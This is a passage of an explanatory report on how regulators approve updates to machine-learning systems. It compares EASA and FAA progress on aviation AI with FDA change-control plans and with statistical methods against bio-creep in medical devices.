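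Other developers have tried to satisfy the existing standards without a special agreement. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk in NASA's archive, presents a workflow intended to meet every current objective at levels C and D, and uses a deep neural network as the case study. At the time, no recognised means of compliance existed for machine learning, even at low criticality.

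### Has EASA approved a learned system?

Forecasts for Europe's first approval have slipped repeatedly. Most concern PilotEye, Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025. According to Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, the agency's framework made a Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of that year.

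In October 2025, however, the pilots' association AOPA said PilotEye was still going through FAA and EASA certification. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Soudain said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named a different candidate for the first approval, a system that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of the runway.

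EASA reviewed its AI work in a paper for a September 2026 conference and mentioned no approved system. AVweb's report on the agency's AI programme that month mentioned none either. EASA had most likely not yet approved one, since it would have had good reason to mention a first approval in its paper. These omissions don't prove that there were none, however, because approvals of individual equipment can attract little publicity.

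PilotEye is a sensible early candidate because it supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems. It is meant to find aircraft those systems cannot detect, such as a glider that does not broadcast its position. If it misses the glider, the pilot is no worse off than without it, unless relying on it has led the pilot to look outside less often. That change in behaviour might appear only after months of use.

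CAPA's report also mentions continuous safety assessment once the system is in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), based on a review of standards and interviews with experts, finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague or left to developers and operators. It proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to the certification process. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation told the panel described by Evans that there is a "sweet spot between static and self-learning systems", in which manufacturers periodically update trained models without full recertification. He said regulators and industry still had to define how to do this.

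### Approving a change before anyone makes it

US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes to a medical device in advance. Normally, the manufacturer must make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

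The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the FDA expects a plan to contain. Suppose a hospital monitor warns nurses that a patient is about to deteriorate. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent, meaning that it gives a warning for 90 per cent of the patients who deteriorate, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it on new records to reduce false alarms.

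The plan starts with a description of the modifications. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but the manufacturer could propose to retrain the existing network, with the same inputs and for the same patients, to halve false alarms while keeping sensitivity above 88 per cent. The manufacturer also has to state whether people or software will make the changes, and whether the changes will apply to every monitor or only to those used for a particular hospital or patient.

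The modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data management.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new records, how it will establish the correct answer for each, and how it will keep test records away from the developers. The records have to represent the patients for whom the monitor is intended.
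- **Retraining.** It identifies the parts of the model that may change, what will trigger retraining, and how it will guard against overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training records that do not recur in new patients.
- **Performance evaluation.** It fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. An update that fails them stays out of service.
- **Update procedures.** It explains how it will install the new version, tell users about it, watch its performance and, if necessary, restore the old one.

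The last part is the impact assessment, which compares the modified device with the original and weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the device works less well for some groups of patients. It also considers the changes together. Retraining to reduce false alarms and adding support for a new blood-pressure sensor may each be safe on its own, but the retrained network might depend more heavily on blood pressure and so be more sensitive to differences between sensors.

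If the plan covers only adults, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission to extend monitoring to children. It also generally needs one to change the plan itself, for example by lowering a pass mark that its updates keep failing.

The FDA therefore approves a procedure without seeing the versions it will produce. This resembles defining an aircraft's type design as an update rule with limits, except that the procedure's limits apply mostly to test results, not weights. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act also allows changes that the provider has determined in advance, but prescribes no comparable protocol.

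A program can enforce the formal parts of such a protocol, for example by confirming that the new version has the approved architecture and the pass marks the FDA accepted, but it cannot check whether a nurse correctly recorded when a patient deteriorated.

### Do authorised medical devices learn online?

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised were typically "locked", meaning frozen. Under its current, more permissive guidance, a plan for changes may cover those that software makes automatically and those made for a single patient.

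Some authorised devices adapt to their users in a limited way. One example is the Omnipod 5, an automated insulin pump from Insulet that the FDA cleared in January 2022. Each time the user replaces the disposable pump, about every three days, the system recalculates a baseline insulin rate from the user's recent insulin use. This is much closer to the one-parameter fuel gauge than to a neural network that updates its own weights.

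An insulin pump also gets useful feedback quickly, because a glucose sensor shows within hours whether the dose was about right. The hospital monitor's feedback is harder to interpret, because when the monitor warns correctly and nurses prevent the deterioration, the record shows a patient who stayed well. A network that learned automatically from such records would treat its most useful warnings as false alarms. Someone has to decide how to label these patients, which is much easier before a retrained update than during online learning.

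In January 2025, the FDA said it had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. That total includes devices with no change plan, so it shows much more experience with authorising AI than with letting it change in service.

### How acceptable updates add up to a bad device

A plan that treats each update sensibly can still produce a poor device after many updates. One cause is luck. Suppose the manufacturer tests each update at a 5 per cent error rate, so a harmful version has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If it proposes 20 harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is

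1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 per cent. With quarterly updates, 20 proposals take five years. Not every proposal will be harmful, so the real risk is lower, but the manufacturer doesn't know in advance which ones are.

The other cause is the margin. No finite test can show that two versions are exactly equally good, so developers commonly use a non-inferiority test to check that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. If the margin is 0.02, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90 can be replaced by one with 0.88, and that one by another with 0.86. After ten such replacements, sensitivity may have fallen to 0.70. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

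A larger test reduces the first problem but not the second. With enough patients, an update that is 0.03 worse will almost never pass, but one that is 0.019 worse will pass nearly every time, because the rule allows a decline of that size.

The simplest protection against bio-creep is to compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed, which keeps the total permitted loss at 0.02. Section 515C has a related protection for devices that other manufacturers develop later. Most devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA cleared, not a later version made under the plan.

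If the manufacturer compares each update only with the original version, an update can pass even though it performs worse than the version it replaces. Suppose earlier updates raised the monitor's sensitivity to 0.95 and the next lowers it to 0.89. The new version passes against the original, although it misses 11 per cent of deteriorating patients and its predecessor missed 5 per cent. Nurses who trusted the better version might not notice. The manufacturer could require each update to pass against both the original and its predecessor, but would then reject some useful updates.

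### The approval policies that Feng and colleagues compared

In *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) treat the approval of updates as a long series of statistical tests and ask what an automatic approval policy can guarantee over the whole series. They examine some simple policies that a regulator might adopt but that offer no guarantee about errors. They also design two policies with guarantees. One limits the expected number of bad approvals. The other limits the proportion of approvals that are bad, and the proportion of bad versions among those used as benchmarks for later updates.

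A proportional limit of 5 per cent could permit about five bad approvals in 100, which may be tolerable if a bad version only causes a few extra false alarms and the next update corrects it. A limit on the number of bad approvals is more appropriate when a single bad version could kill someone, but it becomes restrictive over a long series of updates because the manufacturer eventually uses up its allowance.

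Both policies combine three statistical methods. Alpha-investing gives the manufacturer an allowance of permitted error, which each test reduces and each passing update partly restores. Group-sequential testing lets the manufacturer examine the results at several planned points, with stricter pass marks to account for the repeated looks, so a clearly good update can pass before all the data are collected. Gate-keeping puts comparisons in order, so an update might have to pass against the original version before the manufacturer may test it against a better and more recent one.

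In the simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the policies without guarantees. The two controlled policies limited it and still approved most of the beneficial updates that looser policies allowed. This is good evidence that a regulator doesn't have to choose between forbidding updates and accepting gradual decline. But the guarantees depend on the patients and the source of the data staying the same, and manufacturers often want to retrain because these have changed.

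Error control also requires more data. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the tests. To keep the chance of any bad approval in 20 tests below 5 per cent, the manufacturer tests each update at 0.25 per cent. Suppose the manufacturer has to show that the monitor's sensitivity is above 88 per cent, and the true figure is 90 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, it needs about 1,550 patients who deteriorate at the usual 5 per cent error rate, and about 3,400 at 0.25 per cent. If one monitored patient in 50 deteriorates, it has to follow about 170,000 patients for each update instead of 77,500.

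### Testing many versions on the same patients

Few manufacturers could collect records from so many new patients every quarter, so they have a strong reason to reuse old test records. This risks fitting the model to those particular records. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, on the same 1,000 records. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will appear to be about 93 per cent accurate by luck.

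One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. There are then two possible results after the first test, four possible sequences of results after the second, and so on. If the developer proposes ten updates in turn and bases each on the earlier results, the versions it could propose number at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. The Bonferroni correction can account for all of them if each update is tested at a significance level of about 0.005 per cent.

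That pass mark is extremely strict, but the method needs less data than collecting a new set for each test. In the monitor example, one set of about 5,800 deteriorating patients would be enough for all ten tests. Ten new sets, with the same overall limit on errors, would need about 3,000 patients each, or 30,000 altogether. The guarantee holds only if the developer does not see which patients the monitor missed. Otherwise, the number of versions the developer could produce is no longer limited to 1,023.

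Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) develop less strict methods in *Sequential Algorithmic Modification with Test Data Reuse*. One idea is to reuse the error allowance after an update is approved, which does not raise the overall risk of approving any bad update. If the approved update was good, no error has occurred. If it was bad, the guarantee against any bad approval has already failed, and that failure was within the permitted 5 per cent. Their methods also account for the tendency of successive versions to make the same mistakes, which means that testing two of them adds less risk than testing two unrelated models.

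In their experiments, these methods controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier approaches to test reuse. For a manufacturer that expects most of its updates to be small improvements, they are a more practical basis for a change plan than the plain correction. However, they don't address the problem of test records that no longer reflect current patients.

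### What experience in service can show

Service records can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as nurses silencing a monitor because of its false alarms. They are much less reliable for measuring how often a device fails. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as certain malfunctions. If a monitor misses a patient's deterioration but a nurse notices it, the miss may not have to be reported. If nobody notices in time, staff may attribute the harm to the illness.

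A small decline is also hard to detect before the next update. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 150 deteriorating patients a month. Random variation alone would typically move the monthly sensitivity by about 2.4 percentage points, more than the loss that a margin of 0.02 permits. Collecting the 1,550 patients in the earlier calculation would take more than ten months, and with quarterly updates the manufacturer would have replaced the version three times by then. Pooling records from many hospitals helps only if each record identifies the version in use.

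Change plans restrict what can change, so even a long record without incidents under such plans may be little evidence about wider changes. The public also sees only the updates that passed. If a manufacturer rejected nine versions for each one it released, its retraining process would be producing mostly bad models, and the tests would be the only protection. An inspector would want to know this, so an authority could require manufacturers to report failed updates as well. To find out whether bio-creep occurs in practice, researchers would have to test several successive versions of the same device on the same patients.

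Aviation has similar gaps. A poor recommendation from the cruise-level network wastes fuel but is unlikely to cause an accident, so accident records would not reveal it. Evans reports that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its traffic-detection algorithms. Even if these had all been independent tests with no failures, under the trial-count rule they would support only the claim that the tested version fails in fewer than about one in 5,700 encounters.

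### Which parts would suit aviation?

The table shows that much of the medical scheme would suit a retrained advisory network, but very little of it would suit a controller that learns in flight. The entries are judgements based on how each system works.

| Part of the medical scheme | Cruise-level network | Controller that learns in flight |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted changes | New fuel-consumption data, with the same inputs and outputs | A permitted range of weights or behaviour |
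| Tests fixed in advance | The original algorithm can supply reference answers | No time to test new weights before they take effect |
| Comparison with the first approved version | Straightforward, if the aircraft is the same | The first version may be a poor standard once the aircraft is damaged |
| Gradual release and return to the old version | A few aircraft can try the update first | The old version may be unable to control the damaged aircraft |
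| Monitoring in service | Airlines can record the advice, the version and the fuel used | The monitor has to act within a fraction of a second |

For the cruise-level network, Collins could propose a plan that allows retraining only when an aircraft's performance data change. Each update would have to match the original algorithm within a stated margin of altitude or fuel across the whole operational design domain. This would be a modest first trial of approved change in aviation, and a bad update would probably at worst waste fuel.

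The legal basis would not automatically apply to aviation. Section 515C exempts a manufacturer from a new submission, whereas aviation rules require approval for any change that appreciably affects an aircraft's operation. The FAA might be able to use an issue paper to agree on a standard test procedure for later versions, which would make each approval faster. Removing the separate approval for major changes would probably require changing the regulations.

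The pass marks would need more thought than the paperwork. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, so it can accept a monitor that misses one deteriorating patient in ten if hospitals are still better off with it. An aircraft function, however useful, has to meet a minimum level of safety. A margin of two percentage points might be reasonable for altitude advice but would be meaningless for a function that must fail less than once in a million flights. Joby uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. An update to any of these could require far more test data than an update to the cruise-level network, even if it changed fewer weights.

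An airline can also install the same faulty update on its whole fleet overnight. If the fault appears only in fog, many aircraft may encounter it on the same morning, and a second aircraft with the same version offers no independent check. Releasing the update to a few aircraft first would limit the damage only if those aircraft fly in fog before the rest of the fleet receives it.
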